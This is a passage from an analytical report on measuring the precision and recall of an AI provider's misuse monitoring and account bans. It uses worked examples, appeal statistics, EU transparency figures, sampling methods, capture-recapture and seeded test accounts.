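The first factor depends on the customers and the second on the monitor. In the example they are 1/9,999 and 900, so there are about nine correct flags for every hundred wrong ones. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 8% to 9%. For half the flags to be correct, the monitor would have to flag fewer than one innocent customer in 10,000.

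Even a false positive rate of 0.1% per account is harder to achieve than it looks. If a classifier wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless requests, a customer who sends 1,000 of them has about a 1% chance of at least one false flag. If one flag is enough to mark the account, precision in the example falls below 1%. Waiting for several suspicious requests before marking an account reduces the problem. Anthropic warns API customers when violating behaviour across their whole API account reaches certain thresholds.

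Laboratory tests tend to hide this, because many use equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages. On such a test, the monitor in the example would have a precision of 99.9%. *SITO* (2026) tests a commercial text-safety API in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian). It handles the problem better by calculating what precision would be if 1%, 5% or 10% of real messages were harmful, using the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval for both recall and the false positive rate.

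Being pessimistic about the false positive rate matters most when a test produces no false positives, because the estimated precision is then 100% however rare misuse is. A detector that makes no mistakes on 200 harmless messages could still have a true false positive rate of 1.9%. If 100 of a million accounts were misusing the service, its precision would then be about 0.5%. A provider would need about 3,800 harmless test cases with no false flags to be confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

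### From flag to ban

The 1,000 innocent customers in the example will not necessarily lose their accounts. Suppose staff review every flag and ban 81 of the 90 misusers and 20 of the innocent customers.

| | Misusers | Innocent customers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 90% |
| Banned after review | 81 | 20 | 80% | 81% |

Human review has raised precision tenfold, from 8% to 80%, but it has also cleared nine misusers. The provider should publish both precision figures. If it published only the 80%, readers would not learn that staff had investigated about 1,000 innocent customers, some of whom may have had limited access during the review. The 8% alone would make the monitor look useless, even though a false flag does little harm if a reviewer quickly dismisses it. Bans that no person reviewed need a separate precision figure, because they still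 include the classifier's mistakes.

Review helps more when reviewers make different mistakes from the classifier. A reviewer who sees a risk score of 97 next to a conversation may tend to agree with it. Both the software and the reviewer could mistake the hospital's legitimate security tester for someone misusing the service. The share of flags that reviewers confirm therefore can't stand in for precision, and neither can a bank's ratio of alerts to suspicious activity reports.

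### Checking a sample of past decisions

The sound way to estimate precision is to have people judge a random sample of past decisions again without knowing the first verdict. Banks do something similar when they replace their monitoring software. According to the Wolfsberg Group's *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, experts will probably have to rate the quality of a sample of the new alerts.

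It is easy to draw a sample that isn't random. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) checked a language model's judgments of flagged conversations against a human's. The rows in one of its samples were not in random order, and five of the seven items the model judged correctly flagged were among the first 22. A reviewer who read only those rows would have estimated precision at 23%, but it was 8.1% in the full sample. A provider that reviews its most recent bans, or the ones with the fullest case notes, could make the same mistake.

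To keep the second reviewers blind to the first verdict, the provider should remove the risk scores, earlier notes and any emails about the ban. It should also mix in accounts that the first reviewers cleared, because reviewers who know that all the cases ended in bans know the first verdict on each one.

The necessary sample is smaller than most people would guess. If a provider expects a precision P of about 90% and wants to know it to within 3 percentage points (d = 0.03) with 95% confidence, the sample size is

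n = 1.96² × P(1 − P) / d² = 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0009 ≈ 385

The total number of bans hardly affects how many cases need checking, so 385 are enough for 100,000 bans or 11.4 million. If two people each spend half an hour on every case, the check takes 385 hours, or about ten weeks of work for one person, which a large provider can afford.

If the reviewers confirm 346 of the 385 bans, the estimated share of correct bans is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 86.5% to 92.5%. For a total as large as Anthropic's latest, that would mean between 0.86 million and 1.5 million mistaken bans. Smaller samples give much less certain estimates. For one category of flags in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, the human reviewer confirmed only nine items, for a precision of 16.4% with an interval from 8.9% to 28.3%.

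A single figure for all bans can also hide a failure in the category that matters most. If a provider bans 10,000 accounts for spam with 98% precision and 100 accounts for biological weapons with 20% precision, its overall precision is 97%. The provider therefore needs a sample of 385 bans for each category of harm it wants to report on, except that in a category with only 100 bans it can review them all.

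Splitting the results by the monitor's confidence is also useful. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used a language model to find posts in which AI agents revealed information about their owners. Human reviewers checked 600 flagged posts and confirmed 463, a precision of 77.2%. The error rate was 12% for high-confidence flags, which implies a rate of about 41% for medium-confidence ones. A provider with similar results could reasonably act immediately on high-confidence flags and send medium-confidence ones to a reviewer.

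Providers should report severity separately from precision, which gives every ban the same weight. Banning an account that broke a minor rule once counts as much as banning one that wrote ransomware for a month, and wrongly banning a hobbyist counts as much as wrongly banning a tutoring company with ten thousand students. Reviewers should therefore record how serious the misuse was and whether the penalty fitted it, and the provider should report how many end users lost access by mistake.

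Reviewing cases is only useful if the reviewers agree on what counts as misuse. The usual check is to have two people judge each case independently and report how often they agree, but raw agreement overstates their reliability when nearly every answer is "yes". If each of two reviewers confirms 95% of the bans, they would agree on 90.5% of cases by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the reviewers achieved. If they agreed on 92% of cases, kappa would be (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

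Reviewers' standards can also shift over time. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes much of a measured rise in nudity and graphic violence on its platforms to better reviewer training and new workflows, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. A provider that retrains its reviewers should have them judge some old cases again before it announces that precision has improved.

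Some cases will stay unclear, such as a security tester whose contract isn't in the log. Reviewers need a "can't tell" option, and the provider should publish how often reviewers used it. If they confirm 80% of the bans, reject 8% and can't decide on 12%, precision is between 80% and 92%. Bans whose records the provider has deleted belong in the undecided group. There should be few of these if the provider keeps flagged content longer than other traffic.

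### Why successful appeals are a poor substitute

Anthropic's figures on appeals can help identify mistaken bans, but they don't show what share of all bans were wrong. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of the appeals. For the first half of 2026, it reports 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans, or about 11%.

But in both half-years, there were only about 3.5% as many appeals as bans. If every appeal in 2026 concerned a different account banned in that period, and Anthropic decided all of them correctly, it banned at least 42,000 accounts wrongly and at least 356,000 rightly. Nobody appealed the other 11 million bans, so precision could be anywhere between 3% and 99.6%.

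People who appeal are also unlikely to be typical of everyone banned, so the share of appeals that succeed can be very different from the share of bans that were wrong. An innocent person with a free account may open another one or switch to a competitor. A business that depends on Claude will probably appeal, and so might a scammer, since an appeal is free. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts, 200 of them (20%) wrongly, and judges every appeal perfectly. If 10% of the innocent users and 2% of the guilty ones appeal, 20 of 36 appeals succeed, or 56%. If 2% of the innocent and 10% of the guilty appeal, 4 of 84 succeed, or 5%.

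Anthropic's Safeguards team designs the detection systems and also handles appeals, so the appeal process doesn't provide an independent judgment either. If the team misreads a type of legitimate research as an attack, it may do so again on appeal.

The share of banned users who appealed barely changed, but their success rate rose from 3% to 11%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, but it may also have judged appeals more generously or banned more people for reasons that are easy to disprove, such as their location.

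Meta's figures raise a similar suspicion. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* points out that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy, a former data scientist on the trust and safety team at the design company Canva, takes this as a sign that Meta was wrongly blocking more content, but not as an estimate of how much. Independent experts whom Meta commissioned similarly advised it in 2019 to publish how often appeals succeed, but not as its only public measure of accuracy.

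Independent review solves only part of the problem. People in the EU can take disputes with social media platforms to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body. According to its *Transparency Report* for the year to March 2026, it disagreed with the platforms in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases in which it could review the content. That figure includes complaints about posts that a platform had left up. For suspended accounts, the closest equivalent to an API ban, the rate was 35%.

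This is far above Anthropic's 11%, but the cases come from people who cared enough to go to an outside body. Of the more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, the Centre could decide fewer than 150 on the evidence, because the platforms mostly didn't supply the content. When that happens, the Centre may decide for the user by default. Including those default decisions would have raised its overall figure from 59% to 88%.

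A large number of reversals is also hard to interpret. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presents almost 50 million reversed decisions as a success. These reversals show that a right to appeal is worth having. If they were justified, at least that many decisions were wrong, but the true number could be many times higher.

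### What platforms report under European law

Some companies have defined accuracy by the results of appeals. TikTok (2023) said the appropriate measure was the share of appealed videos and ads that it did not reinstate, which was about 94% for its automated moderation in September 2023. By this definition, a company's measured accuracy rises when it rejects a larger share of appeals.

The common EU templates now include precision and recall. The table below shows the overall figures that the eight largest social media platforms reported for the second half of 2025, as collected by Trujillo and colleagues. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct, including decisions not to act.

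| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

The text of TikTok's report, as quoted by Social Media Today, also gives the 97.6% figure, as the share of automated enforcement decisions "confirmed as correct". It is unclear from that phrase who confirmed the decisions and whether they knew the first verdict. The same article gives 93.8% as the share of all violating content that TikTok's automated systems acted on without human review. This matches the recall figure exactly, so TikTok's "recall" probably excludes violations that the company never found.

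The accuracy figure supports that reading. With TikTok's precision and recall, a classifier's accuracy can't be below 91.7%, and it would be that low only if the data included no harmless videos that the classifier correctly left alone. TikTok reported 91.8%, just above that minimum. If all three figures describe the same videos, about 96% of those videos broke the rules, which can't be true of everything people upload to TikTok.

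The same calculation for YouTube's user content gives about 1%. The result may look so poor because YouTube seems to have measured recall against a far wider set of videos. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same set of decisions, because its precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least 89%, which is higher than the accuracy it reported. It may have averaged results from several systems or countries.

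The rules allow much of this variety. Under the European Commission's instructions, companies must report the accuracy, precision and recall of "automatically removed content", although recall depends on content the system failed to remove. Companies must explain their method but can choose it, and they don't have to use random samples or blind review. The largest platforms must also break the figures down by language. Trujillo and colleagues found that only four of the eight did so, while three gave figures by country and Pinterest gave neither.

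A change of definition can look like a change in performance. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, before the common template applied. The figure for the next half-year was a precision of 97.6%. The two figures may measure different things, so the drop doesn't show that TikTok's moderation became worse.

Davy considers the accuracy indicators published so far under the EU rules essentially meaningless. That seems right for comparisons between platforms. Meta's worldwide figures, first published in December 2025, are more useful because Meta clearly defines them as the percentage of removals that were correct. Meta puts them at more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. These are lower than the 96% and 97% in its EU filings, probably because the filings cover automated systems in Europe.

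Meta also points out that it wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all pieces of content produced on the two platforms. That rate is far lower than the error rate of one in ten among removals because most of the content was never at risk of removal.

### How to get high precision by catching less

A provider could achieve high precision by flagging only the most obvious cases, without improving its monitor. The table below applies three thresholds to the invented provider with 1 million accounts and 100 misusers.

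| Threshold | Misusers flagged | Innocent customers flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 90% |
| Medium | 60 | 60 | 50% | 60% |
| High | 20 | 1 | 95% | 20% |

At the high threshold, the monitor flags people who ask for ransomware and name the hospital they plan to attack. Almost every flag is correct, but 80 of the 100 misusers keep their accounts, probably including the most careful ones. Facebook's EU figures, 96% precision and 52% recall, may reflect a milder version of the same trade-off.

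A provider can also raise precision by changing what it counts. If it adds a million bans for an easily checked offence, such as opening an account in an unsupported country, overall precision rises even though the provider is no better at recognising malware. A vaguer usage policy has a similar effect, because reviewers can then find a violation in almost any account.

The best threshold depends on what happens after a flag. Moving from the medium threshold to the low one catches 30 more misusers but also flags 940 more innocent customers, so only 3% of the additional flags are correct. That rate is far too low to justify automatic bans, but if the misuse is work on a biological weapon, finding 30 more people is well worth 970 extra reviews.

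The Wolfsberg Group treats this as a question of risk appetite. It says a bank should explain and agree in advance how likely its model is to miss suspicious activity, and that a new system may reasonably miss some of what the old one caught if its alerts are more useful. An AI provider could make the same choice openly by publishing its threshold's precision and estimated recall for each type of harm.

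## Estimating the misuse that monitoring misses from live traffic

A provider can estimate how many of its past flags were correct by checking a sample of them, but recall also depends on how many misusers the monitor missed. To find that number, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, recommend estimating the share of unflagged material that breaks the rules. They tested a keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of which human raters had marked as toxic. The filter removed 57,000 comments, of which 58%, or about 33,000, were toxic. Of the comments it left up, 4.1%, or about 67,000, were toxic. Its recall was therefore only 33%, but its accuracy was nearly 95% because most comments were harmless and it left them up.

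In that test, about one unflagged comment in 24 was toxic. Serious misuse of an API may involve only one account in 100,000, so missed cases are much harder to count.

### Reviewing unflagged accounts at random

The simplest method is to pick unflagged accounts at random and have people review them. If x of n accounts turn out to be misusing the service, the estimated share is x/n. With rare misuse x is often zero, but the monitor may still have missed many people. If a share p of unflagged accounts are misusing the service, the chance that n random ones are all innocent is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

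p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 reviews without a single find, for example, as many as 1 in 1,000 unflagged accounts could still be misusing the service.

The invented provider has 1 million accounts, and its monitor flags 90 of the 100 misusers. The ten it misses make up about 1 in 100,000 of the unflagged accounts, so a review of 3,000 unflagged accounts will almost certainly find none of them. The provider could then say only that it had missed at most about 1,000 misusers, so its recall could be anywhere from 8% to 100%. To show that recall is at least 50%, it would have to review about 33,000 accounts and find no misusers. To show that recall is at least 90%, it would have to review more than 250,000 accounts and find none, but a sample of that size would normally contain two or three of the ten misusers.

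*Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes Facebook policies that only 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 items violate. Facebook could label roughly 1,000 items a day for each policy, so on many days the sample contained no violations. For these policies, it gave regulators an upper bound instead of a best estimate. Pooling 30 days of samples would give about 30,000 labels, but even if none were violations, the upper bound would still be 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. Pooling also hides a spike that lasts only a few days.

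Sampling works much better for common violations than for rare ones. YouTube reviews thousands of sampled views a day to estimate the share that go to videos breaking its rules. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), an assessment that Google paid for, puts this share at 0.18% in early 2021, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. At 4,000 views a day, a quarter's sample would contain more than 600 violations, enough for a precise estimate. If only one view in 100,000 broke the rules, the same sample would contain three or four.

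The rates on Facebook are similar to YouTube's. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21%. An AI provider could probably measure spam this way, and perhaps scams, but for biological weapons it should expect to publish only an upper bound.

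The estimate also depends on the unit sampled. Meta samples views, so a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than one seen once. Facebook (2019) compares this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. An AI provider that sampled individual requests would similarly give more weight to heavy users. That suits spam, which does more harm in larger volumes, but it would almost never pick up somebody who asks 20 questions about nerve agents. For rare and severe harms, it is better to sample accounts and show reviewers enough of each account's traffic to recognise an attack spread over many requests.

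The provider has to count correct flags in the same unit as missed misuse. Meta reports prevalence as a share of views but counts removals in pieces of content, so nobody outside the company can calculate recall from the two.

The monitor may flag some sampled accounts a week later, so the provider should wait before counting them as missed, and state how long it waited. Changes to the definition of misuse also affect the estimate. When YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025, its estimated share of violating views rose slightly, as Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* notes.

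### Looking below the alert threshold

Reviewers find more misuse per hour if they concentrate on accounts that almost triggered a flag. Banks do this in below-the-line testing, in which investigators review a sample of cases that scored just under the alert threshold. If many of these cases are suspicious, the threshold is too high.

U.S. Bank ignored clear results from such tests. Its software ran 22 sets of rules over customers' transactions, and the bank capped the number of alerts from the six most productive sets. In November 2011, its staff concluded that over the past year an average of 50% of the transactions they had sampled below the caps had led to a suspicious activity report. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, reports this in *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), which explains its fine against the bank. According to the US Department of Justice's *Manhattan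 US Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against US Bancorp*, the tests regularly showed that more than 25% of the transactions, and as many as 80%, should have led to a report.

The bank had about 30 investigators and would have needed more if it had raised the caps. Instead, it stopped the tests in April 2012. A later review, mostly of six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, found that suppressed alerts had kept the bank from reporting more than $318 million in suspicious activity.

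An AI provider could be tempted in the same way, since a lower threshold also means more work for its reviewers. Having someone other than the monitor's developers run the tests would help. In *Post-Implementation Testing, Tuning, and Validation*, the Central Bank of the UAE asks banks for an appropriate level of independence in this work. FinCEN criticised U.S. Bank because the employee who validated its monitoring software was also responsible for managing it.

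U.S. Bank also missed cases because its software raised no new alert on an account that had set one off in the past 90 days, however suspicious the account's later activity looked. A limited check of three rules found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. An AI provider that silences repeat flags to reduce its reviewers' workload should therefore sample the silenced flags as well as the low-scoring traffic.

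Below-the-line testing is good for showing that a threshold is badly placed, but it is much less useful for estimating recall because it covers only a narrow band of scores. The Wolfsberg Group complains that banks typically lower an existing threshold by about 10% and look at what turns up, which is unlikely to improve detection much. The group prefers to use below-the-line reviews to try out entirely new models. This makes sense because a launderer whose method the rules don't cover may score close to zero, so a small change to the threshold would still miss him.

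The solution is to sample accounts with every score, but to sample the suspicious ones more heavily. Each misuser in the sample then counts as several, depending on how small the chance was of picking that account:

estimated missed misusers = sum of 1 / (chance of selection), over all misusers found

In the invented example below, a monitor flags accounts with a risk score of 90 or more and has correctly flagged 150 misusers.

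| Risk score | Unflagged accounts | Accounts reviewed | Misusers found | Each one counts as | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–89 | 1,000 | 500 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 50–79 | 19,000 | 950 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 0–49 | 980,000 | 1,960 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

The provider estimates that it missed 50 misusers, so its estimated recall is 150/200, or 75%. If it had looked only at scores of 80 to 89, it would have estimated ten missed misusers and a recall of 94%.

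The estimate is weakest in the bottom row, where finding a single misuser would have counted as 500 and cut estimated recall from 75% to 21%. By the 3/n rule, finding none among 1,960 accounts still allows for up to 1,500 missed misusers in that row. The most skilled attackers are probably there, because phrasing that the classifier doesn't recognise gets a low score. Sorting the accounts by a second score, from a different kind of model, would move some of these attackers into rows where reviewers read more.

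Reasonably good scores greatly reduce the amount of labeling needed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The chance of selecting an image or video depends on its views multiplied by a risk score. This made the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times as high as sampling by views alone, depending on the policy. In Wei and colleagues' tests on news comments, the best way of dividing the comments by score needed about half as many labels as random sampling.

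Bad scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the weights correct for the uneven sampling. When Dobi and colleagues made the scores much worse in a simulation, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the confidence interval became 63% wider. Sampling high-scoring items too heavily also widens the confidence interval. In another simulation, raising the score to the fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide as it was with the plain score, because a few items that were unlikely to be selected then carried very large weights.

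The correction works only if every account has some chance of selection. For this reason, Pinterest adds a small constant to each score and assigns a typical score to new content that has none. If an AI provider leaves its largest customers out of the sample because their contracts are sensitive, no weighting can correct for their absence, and the provider should state that its published recall excludes them.

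### Cases that outsiders discover first

Sampling relies on reviewers recognising misuse when they read it. Police, victims, researchers and other companies sometimes discover cases in other ways. The provider can then trace each case to an account and check whether its monitor had flagged that account before the tip arrived:

recall ≈ outside cases that the monitor had already flagged / all outside cases traced to an account

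If outsiders report 40 cases in a year and the monitor had already flagged 26 of them, its estimated recall is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 78%. This method costs almost nothing and doesn't require anyone to read randomly chosen customers' conversations.

The denominator must contain only cases that outsiders found. The Wolfsberg Group defines recall for banks as the share of "all known instances" of suspicious activity that a model identifies. If the provider in the example correctly flagged 1,300 accounts over the year, including the 26, it knows of 1,314 misusers and could report a recall of 99% by that definition. The figure is high because the monitor itself found nearly all the known cases.

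Facebook used to publish a "proactive rate", the share of removed content that the company found before a user reported it. For hate speech, the rate rose to more than 97%. Facebook (2021) warned that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and said it therefore focused on prevalence.

Cases found by outsiders are rarely typical of all misuse, so recall measured on them can be too high or too low. It is too high if outsiders mostly notice clumsy operations, which the monitor also catches easily. Outsiders also find mostly misuse with victims, such as scams and ransomware, so a recall of 65% on these cases is weak evidence of how well the monitor detects someone designing a pathogen.

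Estimated recall is too low if the monitor stops people before they do harm. Suppose 100 people try to build ransomware, and the monitor flags 70 of them, who lose their accounts before they attack anyone. The other 30 attack hospitals, and the police trace ten of them. The monitor had flagged none of those ten, so recall estimated from the traced attackers is 0%, when the true figure is 70%.

The best outside cases therefore come from sources that would list an account whether or not its owner succeeded. For instance, records seized by police from a criminal group might show every account the group opened, including those the provider closed within an hour. A few such lists could be more useful than hundreds of complaints from victims.

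Deleted logs also bias the estimate. Providers tend to keep flagged conversations for longer than other traffic, so a case that comes to light after three months is easier to trace if the monitor caught it. Suppose the monitor flagged 20 of 40 outside cases, and the provider can still trace all 20 of those but only five of the rest. It would calculate recall as 20/25, or 80%, although true recall is 50%. Providers should report the cases they couldn't trace next to the estimate, and a provider with many of them should not publish a single figure for recall.

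### Comparing two detectors

The calculation with outside cases treats outsiders as a second detector. A provider can also build the second detector itself and measure how much the cases found by the two detectors overlap. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of wild animal populations. They catch, tag and release some animals, then catch a second batch and count how many have tags. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) covers a version for factories, in which two inspectors check the same products for defects.

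Suppose detector A, the provider's normal monitor, finds 200 misusers. Detector B finds 50, and 20 of these are among A's 200.

| | Found by B | Not found by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Not found by A | 30 | 270 (estimated) | 300 (estimated) |
| Total | 50 | 450 (estimated) | 500 (estimated) |

If B's finds are a fair sample of all misusers, A's recall is the share of them that it also found, 20/50 or 40%. The 200 misusers that A found are then 40% of the total:

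total misusers ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 200 × 50 / 20 = 500

Together, the detectors found 230 people, so about 270 escaped both. That estimate depends entirely on the assumption that the detectors are independent, meaning that a misuser whom A finds is no more or less likely than any other misuser to be found by B. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), a paper on counting disease cases, notes that this assumption is often questionable and biases the estimated total when it is wrong.

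It is probably wrong for misuse monitoring, because some misusers are much easier to catch than others. The next table shows a population that would produce exactly the same finds.

| | Misusers | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 400 | 200 | 40 | 20 |
| Careful | 1,600 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 200 | 50 | 20 |

Here the provider would still calculate 500 misusers and a recall of 40% for A, but there are really 2,000 misusers and A's recall is 10%. Both detectors find careless misusers more easily, so their finds overlap more than they would by chance, even though neither detector influences the other. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) reports that such positive dependence is common in public health and demography, where it makes estimated totals too low.

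Two AI classifiers could easily have this problem, especially if the provider built both on the same model or trained B on cases that A had found. A trick that fools one would then often fool the other. A second detector that looks at payment details or links between accounts would be better than another classifier run on the same text, though a careful attacker may still hide both what he asks for and who pays for it.

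Dependence can also be negative, meaning that B is less likely to find a misuser if A has found them. This happens if A's flags lead to immediate bans, because little of those accounts' traffic then reaches B. Suppose there are 500 misusers, but early bans prevent B from finding ten of the 20 that both detectors would have found. B now finds 40, ten of which A also found, so the formula gives 200 × 40 / 10 = 800 misusers and a recall of 25%. The provider can avoid this by running both detectors on the same stored traffic from before any bans. This also helps meet another standard assumption of the method, that nobody joins or leaves the population between the two counts.

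Someone also has to confirm that the accounts found were real misusers. If 20 of B's 50 finds were innocent customers whom A had correctly not flagged, A's recall would be 20 out of 30, or 67%, instead of 40%. With an overlap of only 20, chance alone gives the original estimate a 95% interval of about 28% to 54%. If the provider has ruled out early bans and confirmed every find, the main remaining error probably makes recall look too high, so the provider could reasonably publish the 40% as a likely ceiling on recall.

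A third detector would help, because the provider could then estimate how strongly the detectors in each pair depend on each other. All three would still miss some misusers, and any estimate of how many would still rest on an assumption.

Anthropic has compared two detectors on real conversations, although it didn't use them to estimate total misuse. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, took a random sample of conversations on Claude.ai and had a Claude model score each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. They grouped similar conversations and checked what share of each group the company's safety classifiers had flagged. The classifiers had flagged 60% of a group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% of a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

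These percentages would measure recall only if every conversation in the group had broken the rules. Tamkin and colleagues treated the Claude model's scores as the truth, so a violation that the model also failed to detect would not count as missed. Still, the comparison showed Anthropic's staff specific weaknesses to fix, which an overall recall of 40% would not have shown.

### Reading innocent customers' conversations

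Almost everyone whose conversations end up in these samples is innocent. In the example with three bands of scores, reviewers read 3,410 accounts to find seven misusers. Some of the other 3,403 accounts may contain conversations about an illness or confidential company documents, and one account could hold the conversations of a whole school. If the sample is weighted by risk score, reviewers read fewer accounts, but a larger share of them belong to innocent customers who look suspicious, such as security testers and virologists.

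An AI reviewer could do most of the reading. It could return only a verdict and a category for each account, and pass an account to a person only if it seemed to contain misuse. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent accounts, people would have to read about 250 innocent accounts from a sample of 250,000.

This is also affordable. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising and grouping conversations, cost $48.81 to run on 100,000 conversations. At that price, running it on the whole sample would cost about $12,000 if each of the 250,000 accounts had 100 conversations.

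For the rarest harms, however, the AI reviewer's mistakes can overwhelm the estimate. Dobi and colleagues work out the effect for Pinterest, which now has language models label its samples. If a model recognises a share r of violations and wrongly marks a share f of harmless items, then

measured share = r × true share + f × (1 − true share)

With a true share of 0.1%, r = 90% and f = 0.1%, the measured share is 0.19%, and about half of the apparent violations are false. The provider can correct for this if it knows r and f:

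true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

That gives 0.1% again. But if the true share is 1 in 100,000, about 99% of the finds are false, and the correction subtracts one number from another that is nearly equal. If the provider believes that f is 0.10% when it is really 0.11%, the error in the estimate is about ten times the true share. For harms this rare, people have to check every find.

Checking the violations that the AI reviewer finds doesn't reveal the ones it misses. Misses are the more worrying error if the reviewer resembles the monitor, because it will then tend to miss the same cases and make the monitor's recall look better than it is. Planted test accounts can help estimate how often this happens. Wei and colleagues argued that only human labels give an unbiased estimate. Pinterest's models did about as well as its human reviewers on common violations, which suggests that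 requiring human labels is too strict for those, but using them is still advisable for rare violations.

A switch to AI reviewers also makes it harder to compare periods. In March 2026, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The next report showed nudity and sexual activity on Facebook falling from 0.10%–0.11% of views to 0.07%–0.08%. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in its enforcement, but part of the drop could come from the new way of measuring.

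Some privacy protections make rare misuse harder to find. Clio ordinarily leaves private details out of its summaries and discards any group of conversations that comes from too few accounts, which would hide a lone attacker. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it switches off the minimum group size and lets authorised staff trace the results to individual accounts. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Clio also excludes certain accounts, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

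To protect its users, Pinterest uses the labels only for measurement, never to act against a post or a person, and the reviewing model doesn't see the user's identity. An AI provider could adopt the same rule for spam but hardly for someone planning a chemical attack, and few customers would want it to ignore such a case. The provider could instead tell customers in advance which severe harms it would act on if it found them in a sample, and use everything else only for the statistics.

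## Testing the monitor with planted accounts and red teams

A provider doesn't know how many misusers its monitor has missed, but it can test the monitor with seeded accounts, which it sets up to imitate misuse. It sends their requests through the live service and checks which accounts the monitor catches, much as testers carry fake weapons through airport security. Because the provider knows what each seeded account is doing, it can count the ones the monitor misses without searching all its customers for a few real misusers.

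### Running a seeded-account trial

A provider that wants separate figures for scams, malware and biological weapons needs separate scenarios for each. Closed investigations are a good source of scenarios because they show how real misusers mix harmful requests with ordinary ones. The Date Bait scammers, for example, also used ChatGPT for translation and daily reports. For harms with few known cases, experts have to write the scenarios. Each scenario should specify who the customer claims to be, what they are trying to do, and which request is the first to break the policy.

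Every misuse scenario also needs a legitimate counterpart. If one account imitates a gang probing a hospital's network, another should imitate a security firm hired by the hospital and send many of the same requests. Without these legitimate accounts, a monitor that flagged every customer would get a perfect score.

Testers sign up and pay the way customers do. Most of their requests are harmless, and some accounts start misusing the model only after a month of normal use. For the most dangerous subjects, testers can ask about a harmless substitute that experts consider comparable, so that the model doesn't give out a real recipe if the monitor fails.

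The reviewers may know that trials take place, but not which accounts are planted. One or two people outside the monitoring team keep the list. They must be able to stop a referral to the police before it goes out, and they later remove the accounts from the published ban total. A small review team would notice forty planted accounts in one week, so it is better to spread them over several months.

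For each account, the provider records the time of the first violating request, the model's answers, the time and source of any flag, the reviewer's verdict, and the time and type of any enforcement action. The provider should fix the length of the trial in advance so that it can't keep waiting until the results look good. The table shows hypothetical results after 30 days.

| Stage | 20 misusing accounts | 20 innocent twins |
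|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked at least one answer | 19 | 9 |
| Monitor flagged the account | 18 | 6 |
| Reviewer confirmed misuse | 15 | 2 |
| Provider suspended or banned the account | 14 | 1 |

The provider could truthfully report either that it caught 18 of 20 misusers or that it stopped 14. The largest loss was at the review stage, where staff cleared three accounts that the monitor had correctly flagged, so better case notes might help more than a better classifier. The monitor also flagged 30% of the twins, but these are deliberately hard cases, so that figure is not its false positive rate for all customers.

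### How much 18 out of 20 proves

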